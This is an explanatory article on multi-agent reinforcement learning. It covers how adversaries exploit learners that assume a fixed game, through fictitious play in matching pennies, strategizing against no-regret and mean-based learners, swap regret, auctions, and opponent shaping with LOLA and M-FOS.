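# Multi-agent reinforcement learning when an adversary targets the learner and changes the game

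## What does a learner assume when it treats the game as fixed?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns by trial and error to favour actions that bring more reward in the long run. Multi-agent reinforcement learning involves several agents in one environment, such as players at a poker table or cars on a road. Many of its basic methods were developed for a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, and practitioners often apply them unchanged when other agents are present. This works well as long as the other agents keep behaving as they did during training. But an adversary, meaning a player or outside party that chooses its actions to lower the learner's reward or steer its behaviour, has no reason to keep its own behaviour the same.

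### One learner, one environment

The usual model of the single-agent problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S (the situations that can arise), a set of actions A, the probability P(s'|s,a) of moving to state s' after action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward. Usually, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less.

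The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there onwards under a given policy. The Q-value of a state and an action is the same thing for an agent that takes this action now and follows the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy the Q-values satisfy

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) max_a' Q*(s',a')

An agent with this table of numbers needs nothing else. In each state it picks the action with the highest entry.

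Q-learning estimates the table without knowing P or r. After each move from s to s' with action a and reward r, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max_a' Q(s',a')]

The bracket is a new estimate based on a single observation, and the learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards it. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to Q* with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each entry have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum. The rates 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet this last condition, which lets an estimate move any distance and still settle. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the theorem with the same conditions.

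Watkins and Dayan also assume that the mean reward and the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on time or on what anyone else is doing. This condition is easy to miss because it appears in their description of the problem rather than in the theorem. A process that meets it is called stationary, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) calls stationarity the key assumption in defining an MDP.

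### Adding a second player

A Markov game, or stochastic game, lets more than one player act in each state. The model dates from 1953, a few years before MDPs. Littman brought it into machine learning in 1994 with *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Much later, he noted in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that an MDP is a Markov game whose second player has only one choice in every state.

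Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, write the two-player version as (S, A, B, P, r, H), where A is the set of the learner's actions and B the set of the opponent's. At each step, in state s, the learner picks a while the opponent picks b. The learner receives r(s,a,b), and the game moves to s' with probability P(s'|s,a,b). Each episode ends after H steps, and the next begins from the same starting state. A game of fixed length needs no discounting, and Watkins and Dayan sketch how their result extends to undiscounted problems that are certain to end.

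Let μ be the opponent's policy, V(π, μ) the learner's expected total reward over an episode, and W(π, μ) the opponent's. With this notation, each standard term has a one-line definition.

| Term | Notation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum game | W(π, μ) = −V(π, μ) for all π, μ | One player's gain is the other's loss |
| General-sum game | V and W unrestricted | Interests may clash, coincide or do some of each |
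| Best response to μ | a π that maximises V(π, μ) | The policy that earns most against this opponent |
| Nash equilibrium | π* and μ* are best responses to each other | Neither player gains by changing alone |
| Minimax value | v* = max_π min_μ V(π, μ) | What the learner can secure against anyone in a zero-sum game |
| Exploitability of π | v* − min_μ V(π, μ) | What π loses, relative to v*, against the opponent best suited to beat it |
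| Stackelberg value | max_π V(π, f(π)), where f(π) is the opponent's best response | What the learner gets by committing first |
| External regret | max_π Σ_t [V(π, μ_t) − V(π_t, μ_t)] | Shortfall over T episodes from the best fixed policy, with the opponent's play held unchanged |

In a two-player zero-sum game, the learner gets v* at any Nash equilibrium, and a policy has zero exploitability when it secures v* against every opponent. Rock, paper, scissors has a minimax value of 0, and choosing each move a third of the time secures it. "Always rock" has an exploitability of 1, since an opponent that always plays paper wins every round. In a game with simultaneous moves, the best policy may have to be random, because an opponent can anticipate and exploit any deterministic one. Littman stressed how odd this looks to someone used to MDPs, where some deterministic policy is always optimal.

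General-sum games are less tidy. They can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and a player may profit from committing in public. Suppose the learner chooses the row and the opponent the column, with the learner's payoff listed first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up beats Down for the learner whatever the opponent does, so the only equilibrium is Up and Left, which gives the learner 1. If the learner commits to Down, the opponent does best with Right, and the learner gets 2. If the learner commits to a fair coin flip between Up and Down, the opponent is indifferent between Left and Right, and the learner averages 2.5, the Stackelberg value, if the opponent picks Right. In zero-sum games, committing gives the learner no such advantage, and the Stackelberg value equals the minimax value.

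External regret compares what the learner earned with what a fixed policy would have earned if the opponent had made the same moves. An opponent that reacts to the learner might have moved differently against that policy, so Nguyen-Tang and Arora use policy regret, which accounts for the reaction.

### Folding the opponent into the environment

Suppose now that the learner runs ordinary Q-learning in a Markov game, with a table indexed by s and a and no entry for b. This is independent learning, in which, as *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, each agent treats the others as part of the environment. It is possible to write down exactly which environment that is. If the opponent plays μ, the learner faces

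P_μ(s'|s,a) = Σ_b μ(b|s) P(s'|s,a,b)

r_μ(s,a) = Σ_b μ(b|s) r(s,a,b)

Both lines are averages over the opponent's moves, weighted by how often it makes them. While μ stays fixed, they define an MDP, so Watkins and Dayan's theorem applies and the learner converges to a best response to μ. Treating the game as fixed is reasonable in that case, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues likewise note that single-agent algorithms suffice if the opponents are not learning.

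The assumption fails when μ changes. In a simple football game, the learner might be an attacker one step from the goal. Stepping forward scores if the defender is elsewhere and loses the ball if the defender is in the way. If the defender blocks 20% of the time, the folded probability P_μ(goal | step forward) is 0.8. If the defender starts blocking 90% of the time, it drops to 0.1. The rules, P(s'|s,a,b), are the same in both cases. But the learner records only its own action and the result, so it can't tell whether the defender's policy changed or the rules did, for example by making the goal smaller.

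In this sense, a change in the opponent's behaviour looks to an independent learner like a change in the rules. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can shift when other agents update their policies, even if the underlying game and the agent's own policy stay the same. A learner that also records the opponent's move b can estimate P(s'|s,a,b) separately for each move and check whether those probabilities have changed or only how often the opponent plays each move.

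An opponent can also vary its moves while following a stationary rule. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Folding the opponent into the environment still works if the learner adds its own last move to the state. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues use tit-for-tat to show what goes wrong if it doesn't. Their learner first meets an opponent that cooperates at random a quarter of the time. With the usual payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector while the other player gets 0), defecting earns an average of 2 per round and cooperating earns 0.75, so the learner settles on defection. Then the opponent switches to tit-for-tat, and constant defection earns 1 per round when steady cooperation would earn 3.

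### Which guarantee breaks

When an opponent keeps changing its policy, from μ_1 to μ_2 to μ_3 and so on, each policy yields its own folded MDP with its own optimal table. The theorem guarantees convergence to a single Q*, which no longer exists.

In their convergence proof, Watkins and Dayan imagine writing each past experience on a card and stacking the cards in a deck. They show that the learner's current table contains the exact optimal values of an artificial process that replays cards from this deck. As the deck grows, the average rewards and transition frequencies on the cards approach those of the real process, and so do the optimal values. This step requires every card to come from the same process. If the opponent has changed during learning, the deck mixes experiences from different processes, and the learner ends up with good values for a blend of opponents that may match none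 it will meet.

The condition on learning rates makes this worse, because the schedule that guarantees convergence in a fixed game also slows the learner's response when the game changes. Suppose a learner has a single state, no future rewards to consider and a learning rate of 1/n on the nth trial of each action, so that each entry is the running average of that action's past rewards. If an action gives a reward of 1 for a thousand rounds and then −1 once the opponent adapts, the average takes another thousand losing rounds to fall to zero. A constant learning rate would react much faster, but it violates the requirement that the squared learning rates have a finite sum, and the estimates then never stop fluctuating.

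*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) explains that when all agents improve at once, the basic framework of most single-agent analysis no longer holds. Proofs that rely on that framework therefore don't carry over to independent learning, although *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that independent learners often do well in practice. For zero-sum Markov games, *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) proves that a version of individual Q-learning converges without any communication between the players, by updating some estimates much more slowly than others. This result assumes that the players follow the prescribed procedure, which an adversary need not do.

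Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, instead keeps an entry Q(s,a,b) for every pair of moves and replaces the maximum in the update with the minimax value of the matrix game that these entries form in each state. The opponent's play then no longer has to be stationary, because P(s'|s,a,b) does not depend on how often the opponent plays b. In zero-sum games this gives a policy that is safe against any opponent, provided that learning has covered the whole game. The rules must still stay fixed, so an adversary that alters P or r breaks minimax-Q's guarantee, as it does ordinary Q-learning's.

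### Matching pennies

The smallest example of exploitation has one state and two moves, heads or tails, for each player. The game is zero-sum, and the learner wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the learner shows heads with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails, so its worst case is −|2p − 1|. This worst case is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals the minimax value of 0.

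Suppose the learner uses fictitious play, a method from 1951. It counts the opponent's past moves, treats their frequencies as the opponent's policy, and plays a best response. This is the purest form of folding. In this game, the learner shows the side the opponent has shown more often, or heads when the counts are equal. An opponent that knows the method can keep the same count, predict the learner's next move, and show the other side.

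| Round | Opponent's heads and tails so far | Learner | Opponent | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | heads | tails | −1 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | tails | heads | −1 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | heads | tails | −1 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | tails | heads | −1 |

The pattern repeats forever, and the learner loses every round. After any even number of rounds T, its total score is −T, while always playing heads would have scored 0 against the same sequence. Its external regret is therefore T. Breaking ties with a coin flip only halves the expected loss, because the learner then breaks even on average in the tied rounds but still loses all the others.

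The learner in this example loses even though the statistics look healthy. The opponent has played half heads and half tails, so the learner's model puts the expected payoff of either choice at about zero. The learner has also played half and half, exactly the minimax proportions. It loses because its choice in each round is predictable, which frequencies do not show. The underlying flaw, as Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe it, is that fictitious play assumes the opponent follows a stationary mixed strategy and fails to compute a best response when the opponent does not. Learners that randomise and keep their external regret low avoid this failure, but an opponent can still steer some of them in other games, where the stricter standard of swap regret becomes important.

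Littman found a related weakness in trained policies. His test game was football on a 4×5 grid, where a well-placed defender can block any deterministic attack indefinitely. He trained two policies with Q-learning and two with minimax-Q for a million steps each. In each pair, one practised against a random opponent and the other against a learner of its own kind. All four won more than 99% of their games against a random player. He then froze each policy and trained a new Q-learner, the challenger, to beat it.

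The minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5% of games against their challengers. Littman attributed their failure to break even to incomplete training. The Q-learning policies won none of their roughly 5,500 and 1,200 completed games. One of them had beaten a hand-built opponent 76.3% of the time, the best result of the four policies, so the problem did not show up in ordinary matches. Littman attributed the zeros largely to Q-learning's search for deterministic policies. The game is tiny and the table reports only one challenger for each policy, but the gap is hard to dismiss, and it shows that win rates against familiar opponents do not measure exploitability.

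### Sorting the changes

"The game changed" can mean several things, and results about one often have little bearing on another. It helps to specify what changes, how the change happens, and when the adversary acts.

The opponent's behaviour may change, or the rules may change through the payoffs, the legal moves or the transitions. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) similarly distinguish "parallel" attackers, who make their own decisions alongside the defender's, from "structural" attackers, who alter the problem itself. They add a "data-fiddler", who manipulates the data. In reinforcement learning, such an attacker could falsify the rewards the learner records without changing the game itself.

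The line between behaviour and rules depends partly on how the game is defined. One can always enlarge the game to make the rule-changer a player, with "make this move illegal" among its actions. The distinction is still useful because it affects what the learner can prepare for. An opponent inside the game can only choose from B, so the learner can work out the worst that opponent can do. For a rule-changer, someone has to assume a limit on how much the rules can change, and any guarantee depends on that assumption being correct.

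The game may change through random drift that is unrelated to the learner. It may also change because of an adversary, which is *oblivious* if it follows a plan fixed before play began and *adaptive* if it responds to the learner. Nguyen-Tang and Arora write an adaptive adversary as a sequence of functions, μ_t = f_t(π_1, …, π_t), so its policy in episode t can depend on every policy the learner has used up to and including that episode. If the function never changes and doesn't depend on the learner's policies, the game reduces to an ordinary MDP. If it never changes but does depend on the learner's current policy, the adversary's way of responding is stationary, but the folded MDP still changes each time the learner updates its policy.

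An adaptive adversary need not be hostile. Nguyen-Tang and Arora give the example of a government agent that learns to set taxes while citizens respond by moving to where taxes are lower. An oblivious adversary, which doesn't react to the learner, can still be harmful. In matching pennies, an opponent that knows the learner's tie-breaking rule can write down the winning sequence (tails, heads, tails, heads) before the first round. Planning ahead works as well as reacting against a deterministic learner, so the ability to react gives the adversary an extra advantage only when the learner randomises.

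How quickly an opponent changes also matters. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues distinguish opponents that do not adapt, those that change slowly, within some bound per round, and those that may switch abruptly. They sort algorithms into five groups by how they handle the change, from ignoring it to modelling the opponent's own reasoning.

An adversary can act during training or after it. During training, it can shape what the learner comes to do, and Rios Insua and colleagues call tampering with the training data *poisoning*. After training, it can look for weak points in the finished policy, which they call *evasion* when it works by modifying the inputs. For example, fraudsters evade a fraud detector when they notice that one huge transfer attracts attention and send several small ones instead. Littman's challengers also came after training, and his *Retrospective* reports that critics objected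 to freezing the policy, since an agent that went on learning could correct a habit as soon as someone began to exploit it. Littman still thinks it reasonable to want a finished policy that is hard to exploit, though he allows that continual learning has its place. Matching pennies counts against the simple form of the critics' hope, because the learner there never stops adapting and the opponent exploits that adaptation.

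## How can an opponent profit from knowing how a learner updates?

A learner can avoid the losses of matching pennies by randomising. Many algorithms, called no-regret algorithms, randomise well enough that their external regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the opponent does. External regret is the shortfall from the best single action in hindsight. This guarantee protects the learner in zero-sum games. In other games, an opponent that knows how the learner updates can sometimes steer it into bad choices for hundreds of rounds while its regret stays near zero, without changing the rules of the game.

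### Learners that go by past totals

Let σ_i be the total payoff that action i would have earned against everything the opponent has done so far. Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, plays action i with probability proportional to exp(ησ_i), where η is a learning rate. A larger η shifts more probability to the actions with the highest totals. EXP3 uses the same idea when the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took. It estimates the missing payoffs by dividing each observed payoff by the probability of the action that produced it. Follow the perturbed leader adds random noise to every total and plays the action with the highest result.

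*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) identified a property that all three share, called mean-based, which means that the learner hardly ever plays an action that has fallen clearly behind. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) uses a version in which an algorithm is γ-mean-based if it plays action i with probability at most γ whenever σ_i trails some other total by more than γT. The algorithm is mean-based if γ goes to zero as T grows. Fictitious play also fits the definition because it always plays the action with the highest total, but its loss in matching pennies shows that a mean-based learner can have high regret.

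Because of this property, an opponent that can compute the totals can predict what the learner will do in most rounds, even if it doesn't know the exact algorithm or the learner's random numbers.

### What the opponent can always get

Deng and colleagues study two players who use the same payoff table for T rounds. The opponent's Stackelberg value, C, is its payoff per round from committing first. They prove that against any no-regret learner, and for any ε > 0, the opponent can secure a total payoff of at least (C − ε)T − o(T), where o(T) grows more slowly than T.

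The opponent can get this by playing one fixed mixture of actions in every round. The ideal mixture often leaves the learner indifferent between two actions, and the learner may pick the one the opponent doesn't want. So the opponent shifts the mixture slightly until the action it wants is strictly the learner's best. Any other action then earns the learner less by a fixed amount per round, so a no-regret learner plays other actions in only o(T) rounds. The proof assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats. Without that assumption, shifting the mixture might not break the tie.

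In the Up and Down game from the previous section, with the opponent now choosing the row, the opponent's ideal mixture is to play each row half the time. If it plays Down 51% of the time instead, the learner earns 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left. Each round of Left adds 0.02 to the learner's regret, so a learner with external regret R can play Left in only about 50R rounds. The opponent averages 2.49 in all the other rounds, just short of its Stackelberg value of 2.5.

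The opponent can get barely more than C in some games, such as constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same number. A no-regret learner earns nearly as much as it would have by always playing the best single action against the opponent's average mixture over all T rounds. The opponent therefore gets barely more than if it had announced that mixture in advance and the learner had best-responded. In a constant-sum game, announcing a mixture earns the opponent at most its minimax value, which equals C.

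The same cap holds when the learner meets a stricter standard. Swap regret lets the learner choose, in hindsight, a separate replacement for each of its actions, following rules of the form "whenever I played x, play y instead". If the opponent plays a_t and the learner b_t in round t, and the learner's payoff is u, then

Swap regret = max_π Σ_t [u(a_t, π(b_t)) − u(a_t, b_t)]

where π ranges over all functions from actions to actions. External regret allows only those functions that replace every action with the same one.

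Grouping the rounds by the learner's action shows why low swap regret protects the learner. If an action b were a poor response to the opponent's average play in the rounds where the learner chose b, replacing b would gain a lot, so the swap regret would be large. Low swap regret therefore means that in nearly every round the learner's action is a best response to the opponent's average play in that group. The opponent can't earn more than C per round in such a group, because C is defined as the most it can earn with any mixture when the learner responds optimally.

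A learner with only two actions gets this protection whenever its external regret is low. It can switch entirely to either action or exchange the two, and the gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the two complete switches. Low external regret means neither complete switch would gain much, so swap regret must also be low.

### Beating the Stackelberg value

The protection disappears with three actions. Deng and colleagues prove this with the following game, in which the opponent chooses the row and its payoff is listed first. The 0.1 payoff stands for a bonus that they shrink as the game gets longer.

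| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but it can't get that outcome by committing to a fixed strategy. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner plays Mid and the opponent loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0 whichever column the learner plays. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

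Suppose the game now lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total past payoff. The opponent plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the last 500.

| Rounds | Opponent | Learner | Totals afterwards (Left, Mid, Right) | Opponent earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 | −50 |
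| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 | 0 |

The opponent earns 900, or 0.9 per round, in a game where commitment is worth nothing. (Ties occur in rounds 1 and 551, and breaking them differently changes the result by only a few points.) The strategy works because of the first 500 rounds, in which the opponent loses nothing and Mid falls 500 points behind Right. When the opponent switches to Bottom, Mid immediately becomes the learner's best response, but it gains only one point per round on Right and doesn't catch up until the game ends.

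A smoother learner does only slightly better. Against multiplicative weights with η = 0.1, the same schedule earns the opponent about 730 in expectation, while the learner's external regret is only about 5.

External regret does not detect the problem because it compares the learner only with actions held fixed for the whole game. The follow-the-leader learner earned 0. It would have earned −450 by always playing Left and 0 by always playing Mid or Right, so its external regret is 0. But the opponent played Bottom in all 450 rounds in which the learner played Right, and the learner would have earned 1 in each of them by playing Mid, so its swap regret is 450. Playing Mid in those rounds would also have turned the opponent's gain of 900 into a loss of 900.

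In a general-sum game, the opponent's gain isn't the same as harm to the learner. If the opponent had chosen between Top and Bottom at random with equal probability, the learner could have averaged at most 0 per round, about what it actually got. The learner did miss the chance to profit from a long run of Bottom that it could have noticed.

Deng and colleagues showed that low swap regret is enough to keep the opponent from earning much more than its Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proved the converse. If an algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs over T rounds, there is a game in which an opponent earns R/2 more than its Stackelberg value over those rounds. This game can be artificial, since the opponent may need 2^N actions when the learner has N. An algorithm with high swap regret may therefore still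 be safe in the game it plays, but a guarantee of safety in every game requires controlling swap regret.

Algorithms that keep swap regret low exist, but their regret bounds grow faster with the number of actions. Mansour and colleagues quote a swap-regret bound of order √(TN log N), against √(T log N) for external regret, where T is the number of rounds and N the number of actions. With 100 actions, the first bound is ten times the second, so the learner needs many more rounds before the guarantee becomes useful.

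### Selling to a learner

The idea of exploiting a mean-based learner came from auctions. Suppose a buyer values an item at 1 every day and chooses whichever of buying and not buying has the higher total payoff so far. The seller gives the item away for 500 days and then charges 2 a day for another 500. When the price goes up, buying has a total payoff of 500. This falls by 1 per day, so it stays above zero, the total for not buying, until the last day. The buyer pays 1,000, which is all the items were worth to the buyer.

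A seller who knew the buyer's value could get the same revenue by charging 1 every day. The method is much more useful when the buyer's value changes and only the buyer sees it. If the value is 1 or 2 with equal probability, the item is worth 1.5 on average, but any fixed price earns the seller at most 1 per day. Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller facing a mean-based buyer can collect nearly the full average value. The seller again gives items away early and overcharges later, but offers several options and times them so that the buyer moves to the intended one at each value. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution.

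Buyers can protect themselves in this setting, but they need more than low swap regret. Mansour and colleagues give a game in which the learner runs a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each private value and the opponent still earns a constant amount per round above its Stackelberg value. Braverman and colleagues suggest that the buyer should also compare its results with what it would have earned by playing as if it had a different value. Mansour and colleagues develop a general standard, polytope swap regret, that does cap the opponent's earnings. When the number of private values C is large, their algorithm's running time grows with N^C, where N is the number of actions. With ten possible bids and six values, N^C is a million.

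### The learner as a state to steer

A mean-based learner keeps a running total for each of its N actions, and each opponent move changes those totals in a known way. The opponent can therefore plan how to change the totals over time. Only the gaps between totals affect the learner's choice, so the opponent needs to track only N − 1 numbers.

In the worked example, these numbers are Left's lead over Right and Mid's lead over Right. Each play of Top changes them by (+0.1, −1), and each play of Bottom by (−1, +1). The opponent moves them from (0, 0) to (50, −500), then through (0, −450) to (−450, 0). It gets a positive payoff only on the last stretch, when it plays Bottom while Right leads.

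At (−450, 0), another round of Bottom would put Mid ahead, and the opponent would start losing 2 per round. Putting Left back ahead would take 4,500 rounds of Top, and the opponent would lose 2 in each of those as well. If 10,000 rounds are available, the opponent does much better to extend the original plan, playing Top for 5,000 rounds and Bottom for 5,000 to earn 9,000. It therefore needs a fairly good idea of how long the game will last.

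Deng and colleagues define U* as the highest average payoff along any such path. A schedule fixed in advance can come arbitrarily close to U* against every mean-based learner, and no fixed schedule can guarantee more against all of them. They left open how to find the best path and whether an algorithm can always compute it. They conjecture that at most N stretches suffice, either once from the start or in a repeating pattern.

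### When the opponent doesn't know the payoffs

To follow the learner's totals, the opponent must know the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that the opponent can't, in general, find these out during play. The paper describes two games with the same payoffs for the opponent but different ones for the learner. Whatever method the opponent uses, some no-regret learner keeps it a constant amount per round below its Stackelberg value in one of these games. The opponent could reach that value if it knew which game it was in.

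This result gives ordinary learners little protection, because the proof picks a learner to suit the opponent's method. Standard algorithms reveal more to an opponent. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show this for a learner with two actions that always shifts towards the action that would have done better against the opponent's last move. The direction of each shift reveals the learner's best response, so the opponent can use binary search to find the mixed strategy that makes the learner indifferent between its two actions.

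An opponent can also exploit a learner that uses stochastic mirror ascent, a family of update rules related to multiplicative weights, if it knows the step sizes and the exact form of the rule. The opponent plays each of its own actions repeatedly and infers the learner's payoffs from how the learner's probabilities change. The learner may add random noise to its updates to hide its payoffs, but the opponent can average the noise out. The opponent then commits to a slightly cautious version of its Stackelberg strategy. If the learner's regret over T rounds grows like √T, the opponent's total shortfall from its Stackelberg value grows like T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round approaches zero.

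Learners with low swap regret are harder to exploit beyond the Stackelberg value, but an opponent can sometimes learn its Stackelberg strategy faster against them. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) describes a result of Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli that in some games, the opponent needs exponentially many rounds to learn this strategy against some mean-based learners, but only polynomially many against learners with low swap regret. A mean-based learner's long memory makes it slow to react when the opponent tries a new strategy.

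An opponent that faces several learners may be unable to secure its Stackelberg value. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, gives an example with two learners that want to coordinate and an opponent that has only one action. The learners can settle on either of two outcomes, which give the opponent payoffs of 0 and 1. They start on the one that gives it 0, have no reason to regret it and stay there forever. The opponent therefore gets 0, although its Stackelberg value is 1 if the learners are assumed to choose the outcome it prefers. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee, based on the learners' correlated equilibrium that is worst for the opponent. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which no player gains by replacing one of its actions with another.

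### How hard is it to steer well?

An opponent who fully knows the game and the learner must still find a good sequence of actions. Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical, since two actions and 1,000 rounds already allow 2^1000 sequences. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved that no polynomial-time method can always come close to the best sequence against multiplicative weights unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The gap is a constant amount per round, even when the learner changes very slowly, with a learning rate as small as 1/T^0.99 over T rounds.

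Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended this result to all mean-based learners whose γ shrinks fast enough. They also made the opponent's task easier by letting it randomise in every round while comparing it only with the best sequence of non-random moves, but the task remains intractable.

The proof starts from the hard problem of finding a large independent set in a network, which is a set of points with no two directly linked. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis turn each network into a game. For every point v, the opponent has an "activate" move and a "harvest" move, and the learner has an action b_v. The opponent earns 1 only when it harvests v while the learner plays b_v. Activating v raises the total of b_v until the learner starts playing it, and each harvest lowers the total.

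The game is hard because it includes an alarm action for each link. An alarm's total rises when the opponent activates either end of its link, and harvesting doesn't lower it. If the opponent activates two linked points heavily, their alarm has the highest total and the learner plays it, which gives the opponent a payoff of zero. A profitable schedule must therefore concentrate on an independent set, meaning points with no links between them. An algorithm that always found a near-optimal schedule quickly could also distinguish networks with a large independent set from those with only small ones, which is NP-hard even when the difference in size is large.

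The opponent's problem is easier in zero-sum games. In each round, it can compute the learner's current action probabilities and play a best response to them. This earns at least the minimax value every time, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that even the best possible schedule of actions can earn at most the learner's regret bound more than this. The opponent can earn more than the minimax value because the learner takes time to drop bad actions and reacts a round late, but against a no-regret learner the extra payoff per round goes to zero.

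The hardness result gives a designer little protection, because it only rules out a method that does nearly as well as possible in every game, and an opponent rarely needs one. The schedule that earned 900 in the worked example switches only once and can be found by hand. An opponent who knows both players' payoffs can also easily compute the Stackelberg strategy and commit to it. The hard games are specially constructed, their size grows with the number of rounds, and they depend on exact payoffs. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make good schedules easy to find. Auctions, where the structure of the game helps the seller, show that exploitation can be profitable and practical.

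### Shaping learners that follow gradients

Most modern reinforcement learners have a policy with adjustable parameters, often a neural network, instead of a total for every action. They move these parameters in the direction that raises their reward fastest. An opponent can steer such a learner too, because the learner's next update depends on what the opponent does now.

Write θ for the learner's parameters, φ for the opponent's, V(θ, φ) for the learner's expected total reward and W(θ, φ) for the opponent's. A naive learner treats φ as fixed and updates by

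θ ← θ + η ∇_θ V(θ, φ)

where ∇_θ V lists how much V changes with each of its parameters. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced an opponent, LOLA, that looks one such step ahead. Instead of its reward against the current learner, it tries to raise its reward against the learner as it will be after the next update. With δ as the opponent's own step size, this gives approximately

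φ ← φ + δ ∇_φ W + δη (∇_θ W)ᵀ ∇_φ∇_θ V

The first added term is the ordinary learning update. In the second, ∇_φ∇_θ V measures how a change in the opponent's policy would redirect the learner's next step, and ∇_θ W measures which changes to the learner's policy would benefit the opponent. An opponent using LOLA therefore gives up some immediate reward if doing so shifts the learner's policy in a more useful direction.

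The standard test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Here, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player −3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of naive learners usually ended in mutual defection, at about −2 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and cooperated. LOLA also earned more than a naive learner and had the highest average return in a tournament against several other learning algorithms.

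Tit-for-tat emerges because it changes what the other side learns. A naive learner gains nothing by cooperating with an opponent that always defects, but its gradient points towards cooperation if the opponent reciprocates. LOLA's additional term rewards the opponent for creating that incentive, even if the opponent maximizes only its own payoff.

LOLA needs the learner's parameters, or an estimate of them from observed behaviour, and it looks only one step ahead. It also assumes that the other player is a naive learner, which is wrong when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. Two LOLA agents can move away from a stable point where naive learners would stay.

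*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed several of these restrictions with a method called M-FOS. The method treats the learner's whole training run as a larger game, in which each step is a full episode of the original game. The state consists of both players' current policies, the opponent's move is to choose its policy for the next episode, and its reward is what it earns in that episode. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn to steer the learner over 100 updates in the matrix games. This is the same control problem that Deng and colleagues studied, except that the state holds policy parameters instead of running totals, and the opponent relies on trial and error instead of a known update rule.

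M-FOS doesn't need the learner's code, but its training repeatedly resets the learner and plays through the learner's updates again. An opponent that meets a learner only once, and has no similar learner to train against, could not train this way. In the matrix games, M-FOS also observes the learner's exact policy after every episode.

With these advantages it exploits naive learners severely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in tests it earned more against every opponent than the −1 per round that players get from mutual cooperation. Lu and colleagues found that against naive learners it rediscovered zero-determinant extortion, a strategy Press and Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner fixes a linear relation between the two players' payoffs so that it gets the larger share of any improvement over mutual defection.

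Suppose the extortioner insists on three times the learner's improvement over −2. If the learner always cooperates, the extortioner averages about −0.71 and the learner about −1.57. This is better for the learner than −2, so its gradient leads it to accept. To refuse and punish the extortioner in the hope of a better deal, the learner would have to understand that the extortioner might change its policy in response, but a naive learner assumes that policy is fixed.

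M-FOS also exploited LOLA. Foerster and colleagues had found no further gain from attacking LOLA with methods that look more gradient steps ahead, and suggested that two LOLA agents form a stable pair among local, gradient-based rules. That result still holds for those rules, but an opponent that plans over a long training run isn't confined to them.

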